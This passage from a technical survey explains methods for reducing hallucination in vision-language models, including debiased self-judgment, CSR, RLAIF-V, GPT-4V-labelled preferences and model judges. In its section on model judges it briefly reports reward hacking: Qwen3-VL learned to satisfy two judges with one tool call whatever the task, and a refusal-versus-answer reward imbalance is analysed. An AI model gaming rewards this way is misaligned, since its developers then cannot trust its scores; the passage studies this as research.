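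The debiased score has the same form. Dividing it by $1+\alpha$ doesn't change which sentence comes out on top, and leaves

$$s_{\text{img}}(a) - \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,s_{\text{blind}}(a)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, then, the method subtracts half of the blind score, and no value of $\alpha$ subtracts more than all of it.

How much of the language prior to subtract depends on the kind of wrong answers. In some of the benchmarks that Lin and colleagues studied, the wrong captions are the correct one with its words shuffled. The prior helps there, and a model can often pick the correct caption without seeing the image. Other benchmarks use plausible wrong captions, such as "people are cooking in a kitchen" for a photograph of people posing in one. People write about cooking in kitchens more often than posing in them, so the prior favors the wrong caption. But subtracting the prior fully makes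 the model overrate rare text.

The sentences a VLM proposes are all fluent, so when it judges them itself, language bias can often give them high scores even if they don't match the image. This is a reason to correct strongly for the bias. But the bias also reflects useful background knowledge. For example, computer mice lie next to laptops more often than staplers do, and knowing this improves the model's guess when part of a photograph is blurred. A partial correction keeps some of this knowledge.

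The two formulas don't match exactly, because Yang and colleagues use raw logits instead of log-probabilities. Adding the same positive amount to every token's logit raises their "Yes" score without changing any token's probability. Subtracting the logit of "No" would avoid this.

### Choosing a caption sentence by sentence

The simplest use of the score leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model generates five candidates for the next sentence, with a penalty that keeps them from being too similar. It scores each candidate with and without the image, adds the one with the highest debiased score to the caption, and repeats the process for the following sentence. It never revises an earlier choice. A caption takes 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for ordinary greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token.

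With $\alpha = 1$, this lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 22.4% to 15.2%, InstructBLIP's from 29.0% to 20.1% and mPLUG-Owl2's from 23.1% to 14.2%. LLaVA's FaithScore rose from 84.6 to 89.3, so the improvement wasn't confined to the objects on CHAIR's list. LLaVA starts at 22.4% here and near 50% in most other experiments, probably because these captions were short, as the timing comparison uses a 64-token version of the test. Yang and colleagues don't report caption length or coverage, so shorter or less complete captions could account for some of the reduction.

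Their ablation separates the effect of self-judgment from that of the correction:

| How LLaVA-1.5 picks the next sentence | CHAIR-S |
|---|---|
| At random from the five candidates | 24.4% |
| By the ordinary score | 19.0% |
| By the debiased score | 15.2% |

Random choice did worse than greedy decoding, presumably because the similarity penalty pushes the model toward sentences it would not normally write. The ordinary score lowered the greedy 22.4% by 3.4 points, and the correction lowered it by another 3.8, roughly doubling the benefit. However, 3.8 points is 19 captions out of 500, so the true effect could be noticeably smaller or larger.

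Other methods apply a similar subtraction to individual words. The best known, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), scores every possible next token twice, once with the image and once with a distorted copy, and favors tokens whose score depends on the undistorted image. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, VCD reduced LLaVA's CHAIR-S only to 20.7% and raised mPLUG-Owl2's to 25.5%. *Breaking the Illusion* (2026) reports a CHAIR-S of 51.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B both with and without VCD.

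Whole sentences may suit the method better than single words for two reasons. A sentence makes a claim that the model can check, unlike a single word such as "a" or "beside". All five candidates are also sentences that the model itself generated, so the correction can't promote nonsense. Word-level subtraction can, so VCD needs an extra rule to exclude improbable tokens.

### Training on the debiased score

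Yang and colleagues also use the score to make preference pairs, without human labels or a second model:

1. The model answers questions about images and writes detailed descriptions. At each step it proposes several sentences, and the one with the highest debiased score goes into the preferred answer while the one with the lowest goes into the other.
2. It continues from the chosen sentences until both answers are complete.
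3. The same model then judges each complete answer. The program removes preferred answers that the model calls incorrect and rejected answers that it calls correct.
4. DPO trains the model on the pairs that remain.

The third step is necessary because the scores only rank the candidates. If all five sentences about the desk mention the mouse, the highest-scoring one does too. But this step uses the model's plain "Yes" or "No" with the image present and doesn't subtract a blind score, so the language prior can influence the data again and let through a plausible but invented detail.

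Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on 6,000 pairs took six hours on one GPU and lowered its CHAIR-S from 48.8% to 27.1%. On more general tests, its MM-Vet score rose from 30.5 to 32.1 and its POPE score from 85.9 to 87.1, while its score on the perception part of MME fell slightly, from 1,511 to 1,501. With 10,000 pairs, CHAIR-S reached 25.8%. VILA, a newer model, improved less, from 31.0% to 28.5%.

The correction mattered less for training than for choosing sentences. Training without the correction still brought CHAIR-S down to 30.2%, so ordinary self-judgment and the cleaning step together account for 18.6 points of the 21.7-point reduction. Leaving out the cleaning step instead gave 28.9%. One reason could be that DPO uses only the best and worst candidates in the ranking. A moderate bias can easily swap the best candidate with the second best, which changes the caption a user receives, but it will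 seldom swap the best with the worst.

### An earlier method: adding a score for the image

In 2024 a group that included several of the same researchers had tried to correct the same bias from the other side. Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR), by Zhou and colleagues, leaves the language-driven score in place and adds a second score that depends on the image. For a sentence $s$ made up of tokens $r_1, \dots, r_N$, written in reply to the prompt and image $x$, the language score is the probability the model gave the whole sentence:

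$$R_T(s) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

The image score comes from CLIP, which turns both the image $v$ and the sentence into vectors, $F_I(v)$ and $F_T(s)$. The more closely they match, the higher the cosine of the angle between them:

$$R_I(s) = \max\big(100\cos(F_I(v), F_T(s)),\ 0\big)$$

The reward is a weighted sum of the two, with $\lambda = 0.9$:

$$R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1-\lambda) R_T(s)$$

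The model builds answers sentence by sentence, keeping both the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring candidates at each step. A complete answer's reward is the sum of its sentences' rewards, and the answers with the highest and lowest totals form a preference pair. After DPO, the updated model writes new answers to the same 13,000 or so prompts and becomes the reference model for the next round. Over three rounds, LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-S fell from 48.8% to 26.6%, then 23.0%, then 21.0%, though Yang and colleagues list 30.6% for CSR in their own comparison.

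Zhou and colleagues tested each score alone and report the average over all their benchmarks, rescaled so that higher is better:

| Reward used in training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 66.61 | 68.08 |
| Language score only | 68.46 | 68.12 |
| Image score only | 67.49 | 69.23 |
| Both | 72.39 | 71.95 |

Using the two scores together worked far better than using either alone. For the smaller model, the combined gain was about twice the sum of the separate gains. More than half of that model's improvement came from the two CHAIR measures, which count separately toward the average.

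This result is hard to reconcile with the reward formula as published, because the two scores are on very different scales. If a sentence has 15 tokens and the model gave each a probability of 0.8, the language score is 0.8 to the power of 15, or about 0.035. If the cosine is 0.25, the image score is 25. After weighting, the image contributes 22.5 and the language 0.0035. Even the maximum language score of 1 would add only 0.1, which a change of about 0.001 in the cosine would cancel. The language score could do little more than break ties, so training on both scores should give nearly the same result as training on the image score alone, but the table shows a gap of 4.9 points.

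The rewards that Zhou and colleagues list point to the same problem. In the first round, they average about 0.49 for preferred answers and 0.46 for rejected ones, far too low for sums of numbers around 20. The most likely explanation is that the code rescaled the scores in a way the paper doesn't describe. The weight of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that the image determined 90% of the reward. The direction of the effect is clearer, because raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 and then 0.9 lowered CHAIR-S from 40.8% to 28.2% and then 21.0%.

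Zhou and colleagues also prove a theorem about why an image score should help. They replace the VLM with a much simpler model in which the image $x_v$, the text prompt $x_t$ and the answer are all vectors, and training data are unlimited. The ideal answer is a linear combination of image and prompt plus noise, $V_1^* x_v + V_2^* x_t + \epsilon$. The model's typical answer combines the same two vectors with different weights, $V_1 x_v + V_2 x_t$. To represent language bias, they assume that the ideal answer depends mostly on the image, while the model's answer depends mostly on the prompt.

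The language score falls as an answer moves away from the model's typical one, and the image score rises as the answer moves toward the signal in the image. The answer with the highest combined reward is therefore

$$y_w = V_1 x_v + V_2 x_t + c \cdot (\text{image signal})$$

where $c$ is zero if the image score has no weight and grows as its weight increases. The theorem states that training toward this answer with some positive weight on the image score gives a lower expected error than training with none. (In the theorem $\lambda$ multiplies the language score, the reverse of its role in the reward formula, so its condition $\lambda < 1$ means that the image score counts for something.)

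This result follows largely from its assumptions. If a model makes too little use of the image, and the added signal accurately reflects the image, adding a little of the signal will help. The proof even sets $V_1$ to zero, so that the model doesn't use the image at all. The theorem doesn't identify the best weight, and it assumes that CLIP's vectors carry the right information. Whether CLIP can distinguish a photograph with a mouse from the same photograph without one is an empirical question.

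### Predictable statements that are true

A blind score measures how predictable a statement is, and many predictable statements are true. *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-13B answered "seven" when shown a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, just as it did without the picture. Subtracting the blind score makes "seven" less likely, which is right for this picture. If the picture showed the usual seven dwarfs, the blind score would be the same, and the subtraction would count against the correct answer.

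The same can happen in the desk example. "The laptop has a keyboard" is true and highly predictable, so it might score 6.0 with the image and 5.5 without it, like the invented mouse, which gives it the same debiased score of 6.5. Suppose the model also proposes "A green stapler lies near the cup", which is false, and scores it 4.5 with the image and 1.0 without it. Its debiased score is 8.0, so the correction selects this false sentence over the true one about the keyboard, which the ordinary score would have selected.

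Ren and colleagues apply the subtraction to each next token, using the text-only input as the blind condition. They varied $\alpha$ on POPE, where precision is the share of "Yes" answers that are right and recall is the share of present objects that the model confirms:

| Model | $\alpha$ | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 | 92.1% | 72.8% | 83.3% |
| | 1 | 96.7% | 75.6% | 86.5% |
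| | 3 | 96.6% | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0 | 81.7% | 79.2% | 80.7% |
| | 1 | 96.8% | 73.6% | 85.6% |
| | 3 | 98.0% | 68.9% | 83.7% |

The correction removed most of InstructBLIP's false "Yes" answers, but it also made the model miss some objects that were present, and a stronger correction made it miss more. LLaVA improved on both measures at $\alpha = 1$, and a stronger correction brought no further improvement.

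The best value of $\alpha$ also depends on the task. Yang and colleagues also used the debiased score to detect unsafe answers. Attacks on LLaVA-1.5 succeeded 16.5% of the time with no correction, 14.8% with $\alpha = 0.1$, and 20.6% with $\alpha = 1$, the value they chose for captions. That value probably did worse than no correction because the words alone often reveal that an answer is dangerous, so the blind score contains information useful for judging safety.

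Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding*, try to subtract only the harmful part of the language prior. Their method computes the next-token probabilities for the photograph and for an unrelated one. If the two sets of probabilities are almost identical, the next token probably depends on grammar, and the method leaves the scores unchanged. If they differ by more than a fixed threshold, the token probably concerns the content of the image, and the method subtracts the scores obtained with the unrelated photograph. This protects fluency, but it doesn't protect true statements that are easy to guess. Even if the photograph does show a keyboard, the method would treat "keyboard" as a content word and subtract the scores.

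### What the model does when the image is missing

The correction also assumes that a model's answer without an image reflects only its language prior. But asking whether a description fits an image makes little sense when there is no image, and the model may answer "No" just for that reason.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found such an effect in VCD, which uses a distorted image for its blind condition. On POPE's random questions about COCO images, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Yes" 39.2% of the time with the normal image and 28.2% with the distorted one. Because the distorted image produced more "No" answers, subtracting its scores made "No" less likely and raised the share of "Yes" answers to 46.4%. The correct share is 50%, so accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On a harder set of questions about another image collection, the model already answered "Yes" too often.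 VCD raised the share from 54.0% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Instructing the model to answer "Yes" if possible produced gains similar to those of the contrastive methods.

They also found that many reported gains come from the choice of baseline. Studies often compare these methods with random sampling, in which the model sometimes picks an unlikely answer. The rule that excludes improbable tokens prevents most of these picks by itself. The rows with $\alpha = 0$ in Ren and colleagues' experiment used random sampling, and LLaVA scored 83.3% there, well below the 87.1% it reaches with greedy decoding and no correction. The fall in InstructBLIP's recall between $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 3$ doesn't depend on that baseline.

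Neither objection applies directly to Yang and colleagues' captioning results, which compare their method with greedy decoding. Their method also ranks sentences against each other, so a shift would matter only if it varied between sentences. For example, if a phrase such as "in the background of the photo" made the model more likely to say "No" when it had no photo, sentences with that phrase would score higher than they should.

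A blind score depends partly on how the image is removed, and this choice can even reverse the direction of the shift. Leaving the image out altogether made InstructBLIP answer "Yes" less often. The precision and recall above imply a drop from about 48% of POPE questions to 38% at $\alpha = 1$. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Penalization of Language Priors* (2024) shows a similar contrast for LLaVA-7B on random COCO questions. Its own correction reached 97.4% precision and 79.1% recall, while VCD reached 91.4% and 83.3%.

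Using an unrelated photograph gives the model a familiar kind of input and removes more of the original content than distorting the image does. When Zhao and colleagues had models describe distorted images, more than 30% of the image-related words matched those in the normal descriptions, compared with about 0.1% for unrelated photographs. A judge could use the same approach, scoring the sentence about the mouse against a picture of a beach. The unrelated picture must not share objects with the original, because a second desk with a real mouse on it would count against true mentions of mice. Zhao and colleagues pick the image that is least similar according to CLIP. They tested the method on choosing words, not on judging sentences.

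### Limits of access and of sight

The debiased score requires the model's logits, which many closed models don't provide, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Asking such a model the same question many times and counting the "Yes" answers instead would be slow and would hardly distinguish between sentences that the model almost always accepts. In practice, the method suits open models that judge themselves.

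A more basic limit is that subtraction can't correct a visual error. The formula is also equal to

$$S(a) = s_{\text{blind}}(a) + (1+\alpha)\,\big[s_{\text{img}}(a) - s_{\text{blind}}(a)\big]$$

so with $\alpha = 1$ the image's contribution counts double, whether or not the model has seen correctly. If a dark coaster looks like a mouse to the encoder, the image raises the score of the sentence about the mouse, and the correction enlarges the mistake.

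Ren and colleagues argue that such cases are a minority. They tested LLaVA-1.5's CLIP image encoder, without the language model, on the POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly. For each question, they measured the similarity between the image and the text "A photo of a" followed by the object's name. This method answered 83.0% of the questions correctly, with 83.7% precision and 98.3% recall. They conclude that the encoder usually detects the objects and that the language prior causes most of the errors.

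The paper's figures support a narrower conclusion. The three percentages imply that the object was present in about 82% of these images, so most of LLaVA's errors were missed objects rather than hallucinated ones. A test that always answered "present" would also have been right about 82% of the time. When LLaVA had hallucinated the object, the similarity test correctly answered "absent" in only about 15% of cases. A stricter similarity threshold might have caught more of these errors, but the experiment as run gives little reason to think that the encoder had the information needed to reject hallucinated objects.

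## Feedback from another model

If a VLM's image encoder can't distinguish a dark coaster from a computer mouse, asking a better question or subtracting a blind score won't reveal the mistake. A second VLM with a better image encoder might recognize the coaster, which is the main argument for using an outside judge.

An outside judge may help even if it is no more accurate than the model in training, as long as it makes different mistakes. Jin and colleagues found that models were much more likely to accept a wrong answer when it was their own. If an outside judge accepted half of a model's wrong answers, the model itself would accept 80% of them at an odds ratio of 4, which is within the range they measured.

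The judge can also be more capable than the model being trained. Amirloo and colleagues had two sizes of LLaVA-1.6 pick the better answer in pairs from existing datasets. On pairs that GPT-4V had ranked, the 7-billion-parameter version agreed with the ranking 79.1% of the time and the 34-billion-parameter version 90.9%. On pairs in which people had corrected one answer, the figures were 81.9% and about 94%. Neither model had written these answers, so the gap reflects skill at judging, not shared errors. Training the smaller model on its own judgments improved it, but training it on the larger model's judgments gave more consistent gains.

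### Labels from GPT-4V

OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4V was the obvious choice of judge in 2023. In *Silkie*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) collected about 80,000 prompts with images and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of twelve, answer each one. GPT-4V rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical problems. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher average rating was treated as preferred. Training the open model Qwen-VL-Chat on these pairs with DPO produced Silkie.

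*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), an expanded version of the work, reports a labelling cost of $0.004 per prompt, while Sun and colleagues had paid $0.30 per human comparison. On 200 pairs, GPT-4V agreed with human annotators 76% of the time, as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Silkie's MM-Vet score rose from 45.7 to 49.9, and its score on MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers for hallucination, rose from 2.89 to 3.02.

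Averaging the three ratings lets a less faithful answer win by being more helpful. An answer rated 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics averages 4.33 and beats one rated 3, 4 and 5, which averages 4. This may explain a result from Amirloo and colleagues, who trained LLaVA-1.6-7B on the full dataset. The model's score on LLaVABench, a set of open-ended questions, rose from 81 to about 91, but its POPE score fell from 86.4 to 81.8.

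Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *RLAIF-V* that this kind of training mainly distills a proprietary model's ability into a weaker one, and that it doesn't show how to produce good feedback when no stronger model is available. GPT-4V was also one of the twelve models that wrote the answers, and it rated its own answers 4.70 on average, against 3.98 for the next best model. Many pairs therefore trained the model to write like GPT-4V.

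The experiments support this objection only in part, because the ratings added something that imitating GPT-4V did not. Fine-tuning Qwen-VL-Chat directly on GPT-4V's answers, with no ranking, gave an MM-Vet score of 50.7, slightly above Silkie's, but made the model worse at mathematical and college-level questions, where Silkie improved. Running DPO with GPT-4V's answer always preferred gave an MM-Vet score of only 45.9.

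Amirloo and colleagues more cleanly separated the effect of the teacher's judgment from the effect of its wording. They built two sets of 5,000 pairs in which GPT-4 made the worse answer by inserting errors into the better one. GPT-4V wrote the better answers in one set, and LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote them in the other. Training on LLaVA's answers worked at least as well, with a POPE score of 87.5 against 86.8 and a LLaVABench score of 88.6 against 86.8. However, GPT-4V had ranked those LLaVA answers above other models' answers to the same prompts. So a student model may not need answers written by its teacher, though this experiment still relied on the teacher to rank answers.

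### RLAIF-V: judging one claim at a time

RLAIF-V uses only open models. Several of its developers had worked on RLHF-V, the dataset of human corrections, and they designed the new method so that a judge of modest ability could do the labeling:

1. The model in training answers the same prompt several times. The image, the wording and the sampling settings stay the same, and only the random seed changes.
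2. A language model splits each answer into atomic claims, leaving out opinions, and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question. Llama 3 8B does both jobs, after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples from its 70-billion-parameter sibling.
3. The judge receives the image and one question at a time. It rejects the claim if its probability of answering "No" is higher than its probability of answering "Yes".
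4. The answer's score is minus the number of rejected claims, $S = -n_{\text{rej}}$.
5. Two answers with different scores can form a pair. The program keeps at most two pairs per prompt and drops pairs whose preferred answer is too short, so that preferred and rejected answers differ by less than one word in average length.
6. DPO trains the model on the remaining pairs, and the updated model answers a new selection of prompts. Yu and colleagues ran four rounds of 4,000 prompts each.

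Suppose the model writes three captions for the photograph of the desk, which is wooden and holds only an open laptop and a white cup:

| Caption | Words | Claims | Rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "An open laptop sits beside a white cup, with a computer mouse to its right." | 15 | 7 | 2 | −2 |
| B: "An open laptop sits on a wooden desk, with a white cup close beside it." | 15 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
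| C: "A laptop and a cup." | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

For the question "Is there a computer mouse in the image?", the judge might give "Yes" a probability of 0.2 and "No" 0.7. It also rejects the claim about the mouse's position. B and A then form a good pair because they are equal in length but differ in accuracy. B and C tie, so they form no pair. C also beats A, but that pair would mostly teach the model to write less, and the length filter is meant to remove such pairs. If the judge mistakenly accepted both claims about the mouse, A would tie with B, and the method would lose a useful pair but wouldn't train the model on a wrong one.

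The first step samples both answers from the same model so that DPO doesn't learn a difference in style along with the difference in accuracy. When Yu and colleagues replaced the sampled preferred answers with human-corrected ones, the share of answers with a hallucinated object rose from 10.1% to 25.7%. Amirloo and colleagues note that the step resembles ordinary random sampling and doesn't necessarily produce pairs with minimal differences. Any single pair can differ in style, but across thousands of pairs there is no consistent difference for DPO to learn unless the score favors a style.

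The trained model can also choose among its own answers. As the derivation of DPO showed, the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before training acts as a reward. RLAIF-V divides the logarithm of this ratio by the number of tokens $T$:

$$r(y) = \frac{\beta}{T}\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Without dividing by the number of tokens, the reward tends to favor short answers. For example, a 10-token answer with an average log-ratio of −0.03 per token totals −0.3, while a 20-token answer with an average of −0.02 totals −0.4. The short answer gets the higher reward, although the longer one is better per token. In a test with 64 samples per prompt, the answers with the highest undivided reward were 7.7 words shorter than average, and those with the highest divided reward were 3.9 words longer.

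### What RLAIF-V achieved

Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT as the judge, and the 12-billion-parameter OmniLMM with itself as the judge. In the table below, the first two rows come from Object HalBench. The third row comes from MHumanEval, in which people check 146 answers for any kind of hallucination. The last row shows how often GPT-4, using a detailed, human-corrected description of the image, preferred the model's answer overall to GPT-4V's.

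| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | after RLAIF-V | OmniLMM-12B | after RLAIF-V | LLaVA-NeXT-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a hallucinated object | 54.5% | 10.5% | 19.4% | 4.5% | 12.6% |
| Object mentions that are hallucinated | 27.8% | 5.2% | 10.9% | 2.9% | 6.4% |
| Answers with any hallucination (human check) | 67.1% | 44.5% | 52.7% | 35.6% | 53.4% |
| Overall wins against GPT-4V | 16.2% | 22.5% | 18.5% | 28.3% | 35.4% |

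The trained 7B model hallucinated less than the larger model that judged it, which would be unlikely if it had only copied that model. This fits the idea that a model can check single claims better than it can write a long description. But the 7B model remained well behind the judge in overall wins, so it didn't acquire the larger model's general ability. Hallucination fell by 80.7% in relative terms for objects, but by only 33.7% for everything people checked.

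Choosing the best of 32 answers with the DPO reward further lowered the 7B model's object hallucination rate, from 10.5% to 6.8%. For OmniLMM, choosing the best of 16 left the object hallucination rate at 4.5% but lowered the human-checked hallucination rate from 35.6% to 29.5%.

Splitting answers into claims was essential. Yu and colleagues also asked the judge for one overall score per answer and had people check the resulting pairs:

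| How the preference pairs were labeled | Agreement with people | Answers with a hallucinated object after training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B, one overall score | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| OmniLMM-12B, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V, the VLFeedback ratings | 92.3% | 37.9% |

Training on overall scores achieved almost nothing, since the untrained model was at 54.5%. The agreement figures need some caution because a pair counted as correct if people found the preferred answer better than the other or equally good. All but the last figure also match a whole number of pairs out of 30, so the check may have covered as few as 30 pairs. With 30 pairs, the gap between 96.7% and 66.7% is still convincing, but the gap between 96.7% and 90.0% is only two pairs.

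The comparison with GPT-4V is also weak evidence of which judge is better. VLFeedback's answers came from twelve models, so their style varied too, and GPT-4V rated whole answers for more than accuracy.

### Does counting rejected claims favor saying less?

Correct claims don't raise the score. An answer with two wrong claims out of ten scores −2 and ranks below an answer with one wrong claim out of two, which scores −1. Scoring by the percentage of rejected claims would reverse the order, since 20% is less than 50%.

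Yu and colleagues tried both. Counting matched people's judgments on 96.7% of pairs, and percentages on 83.3%. After training, 13.3% of answers had a hallucinated object with counting and 27.1% with percentages. This comparison can't settle the question, because a model that makes fewer claims will also have fewer answers with an error. Counting also did better on a fairer measure, the share of object mentions that were hallucinated (7.5% against 13.9%). Even this measure improves if the model names only the most obvious objects.

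The length filter helps, but it counts words, not claims. "The laptop is open, and the scene suggests a calm and productive morning of work" has 15 words, like captions A and B, but the splitter would extract only two claims from it because it ignores opinions. The caption would score 0 and beat A. RLAIF-V probably has some of the same bias toward fewer claims as Han and colleagues' counting method. Yu and colleagues used only AMBER's yes-or-no questions and not its coverage score, the measure most likely to reveal this bias. But the rise in overall wins against GPT-4V suggests that the answers didn't become less useful on the whole.

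### How much the judge's independence matters

Using its own labels, OmniLMM cut the share of its answers that contained hallucinated objects by 76.8%, almost as much as LLaVA did with the help of a model nearly five times LLaVA's size. A fairly strong model can evidently provide much of the feedback itself once a program has split the answers into claims, which makes the need for an outside judge less clear.

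An outside judge might still have helped OmniLMM, but Yu and colleagues don't compare its own labels with another model's labels for the same answers. In the nearest comparison, described above, LLaVA-1.5-7B improved more with the 34B judge than with the 12B one. Both were outside judges, so that result again concerns the judge's ability. LLaVA-NeXT also isn't fully independent of LLaVA-1.5, since both use a CLIP encoder, although LLaVA-NeXT processes images at higher resolution. The evidence that a more capable judge gives better feedback is therefore much stronger than the evidence that an equally capable but different judge does.

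Feedback from one model can also help others. Yu and colleagues trained four other VLMs on the pairs from OmniLMM's first round. All four hallucinated less, and some improved more than OmniLMM had. The pairs were in OmniLMM's wording, so a model can still learn from answers another model wrote when both answers in a pair share the same style.

### Separate feedback on objects, attributes and relations

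RLAIF-V gives each answer a single number, so the model has to learn from many pairs which words caused the low score. *FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) gives more specific feedback. ChatGPT splits each answer into short segments and lists the claims in each segment by type: which objects exist, what attributes they have and how they relate. LLaVA-1.5 then checks every claim against the image. A segment gets an error label for a type if any claim of that type is wrong.

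In the desk caption, the segment "with a computer mouse to its right" would get an error label for objects and another for relations. It would get none for attributes, because it doesn't describe the mouse.

These labels train three reward models, one for each type of error. During reinforcement learning with PPO, the VLM receives a reward at the last token of each segment $i$:

$$r = -\left(w_o\, r_o^i + w_a\, r_a^i + w_r\, r_r^i\right)$$

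Here $r_o^i$, $r_a^i$ and $r_r^i$ are the three models' hallucination scores for the segment, and the weights $w$ set how much each type of hallucination counts. This penalizes the segment about the mouse but not the accurate one about the laptop. Like the defenders of self-judgment, Jing and Du assume that short yes-or-no answers are less prone to error. Han and colleagues found that this holds better for objects than for relations.

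A separate reward model can also learn the wrong pattern from accurate labels. Amirloo and colleagues trained one on POVID, a dataset in which GPT-4V adds errors to good answers, and another on RLHF-V, in which people remove errors from model answers. On held-out pairs from their own datasets, the models were 99% and 86% accurate. On each other's pairs, the POVID model was only 24% accurate and the RLHF-V model 12%, far worse than guessing. This is probably because both had learned to recognize the original text, which is the better answer in POVID and the worse one in RLHF-V. Reinforcement learning with a POVID-trained reward model made the VLM's answers collapse. FGAIF's labels don't offer this shortcut, because the same VLM writes both the accurate and the inaccurate segments.

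### Building the worse answer from a similar photograph

Another model can also help construct preference pairs without judging any answers. In Re-Align, by Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025), an advanced VLM writes the preferred answer about an image, then blanks out words for objects, attributes and relations. A program finds the training images most similar to the original, and a VLM fills in the blanks using one of these instead of the original. If the result differs enough from the preferred answer, it becomes the rejected answer. Otherwise, the program tries the next image.

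For the desk, the masked caption might be "An open laptop sits beside a white ___". Given a photograph of another desk, the VLM might fill the blank with "mouse", which is a plausible error because it is true of a similar scene. But the program tests only whether the two texts differ in meaning (a cosine similarity below 0.95), not whether the new one is false. If the VLM wrote "mug" where the original caption had "cup" and the similarity fell below 0.95, DPO would train the model against a correct description.

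The retrieved photograph $v_l$ has a second use. Re-Align adds a term to the DPO loss that compares the same preferred answer under the two images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{vDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,v)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x,v)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,v_l)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x,v_l)}\right)\right]$$

Here $v$ is the original image and $\pi_0$ is the model before training. The loss falls when the caption becomes more probable with its own image than with the similar one, so the model can't lower it using knowledge of the text alone. The loss can also penalize true statements, because the second desk may well have an open laptop too.

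The gains were small. LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE score rose from 88.1 to 88.7 on random questions and from 85.10 to 85.16 on the hardest ones. Its accuracy on HallusionBench, a test of misleading images and questions, rose from 46.3% to 47.6%. Its score on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, rose from 66.0 to 68.1.

### Model judges in practice

Developers of large open models use model judges, but often in an easier role than the one RLAIF-V gives them. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes two stages of reinforcement learning. In the first, rules or programs checked every answer on tasks such as mathematics, coding and locating objects. The second covered a wider range of tasks, including captioning and document reading, and combined rules with scores from Qwen2.5-VL-72B or Qwen3.

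These judges compared each answer with a reference answer known to be correct. This mostly requires matching two texts, so a judge can do it without noticing small details in the image. The developers valued the judges for accepting correct answers in unusual wording, which strict rules would reject. But they considered rules more reliable because rules give a model less room for reward hacking. They also used checkable tasks, such as counting objects that appear in unexpected numbers, to correct false expectations from the model's earlier training.

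Judges played a larger role in training Qwen3-VL to use image tools. One model scored the final answer, and another scored whether the reasoning used the tools' output properly. In early experiments, Qwen3-VL learned to satisfy both with a single tool call, however hard the task was. The developers added a third reward that compared the number of calls with a target that Qwen2.5-VL-72B had estimated for each task. Reward models built on Qwen2.5-VL also filtered the examples for supervised training, checking in particular whether answers used the image correctly.

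A judge can also compare two images. *Visual-ERM* (2026) trains a reward model for tasks in which a VLM writes code to reproduce a picture, such as a chart. The reward model compares the picture the code produces with the original, which serves as the reference, so nobody has to write one.

Ordinary captions and open questions often have no reference, so the judge has to assess the answer from the image itself. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward of this kind. Qwen3-VL-235B receives the image, the question and the answer, and labels the answer grounded (+2), partially grounded (+0.5) or not grounded (−2). A refusal scores 0 without going to the judge. On this part of the reward alone, refusing scores higher on average than answering if the model would be wrong more than half the time, so other terms have to reward answering.

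Judges vary widely in how accurate they are without a reference. In *VL-RewardBench*, a judge picks the better of two answers, so guessing would be right half the time. For that benchmark's hallucination questions, *Learning What Matters* (2026) lists scores of 79.8% for Skywork-VL-Reward, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for judging, and 50.5% for MM-RLHF-Reward, another of the same size. GPT-4o-mini, a small proprietary model from 2024, scored 34.5%.

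## Feedback computed from the image

Suppose a program turns the desk photograph by 90 degrees and asks a VLM how far it has turned. The correct answer is 90, whatever any person or model thinks of the picture. Some researchers build rewards from questions like this one, where a program produces the question and its answer together. Such labels cost almost nothing, a fluent but wrong reply can't earn the reward, and the labels stay correct however much the VLM changes during training. No model judge can promise that. (CSR's CLIP similarity is also computed from the image, but CLIP is itself a trained model, and its estimate can be wrong.)

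The guarantee covers only the computed question. A VLM can measure the rotation correctly and still mention a mouse that isn't in the image when it writes a caption. The approach therefore needs either a skill that transfers to the task users care about, or a computable question closer to that task.

### Puzzles made from photographs

Self-supervised learning means training on labels that a program derives from the data itself. Researchers have long trained image encoders this way, on visual puzzles whose answers a program can derive from the image. *SSL4RL* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) turned four of these puzzles into rewards for VLMs, and *SSL-R1* (Xie, Tonioni and colleagues, 2026) used five.

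| Puzzle | SSL4RL | SSL-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation: compare a picture with a turned copy | Name one of four angles | Name one of four angles |
| Jigsaw: put shuffled tiles back in order | 4 tiles | 9 tiles |
| Matching: recognize altered crops of the same picture | Say whether two crops match | Pick the match from four crops |
| Position: find where a patch came from | Name the quadrant | – |
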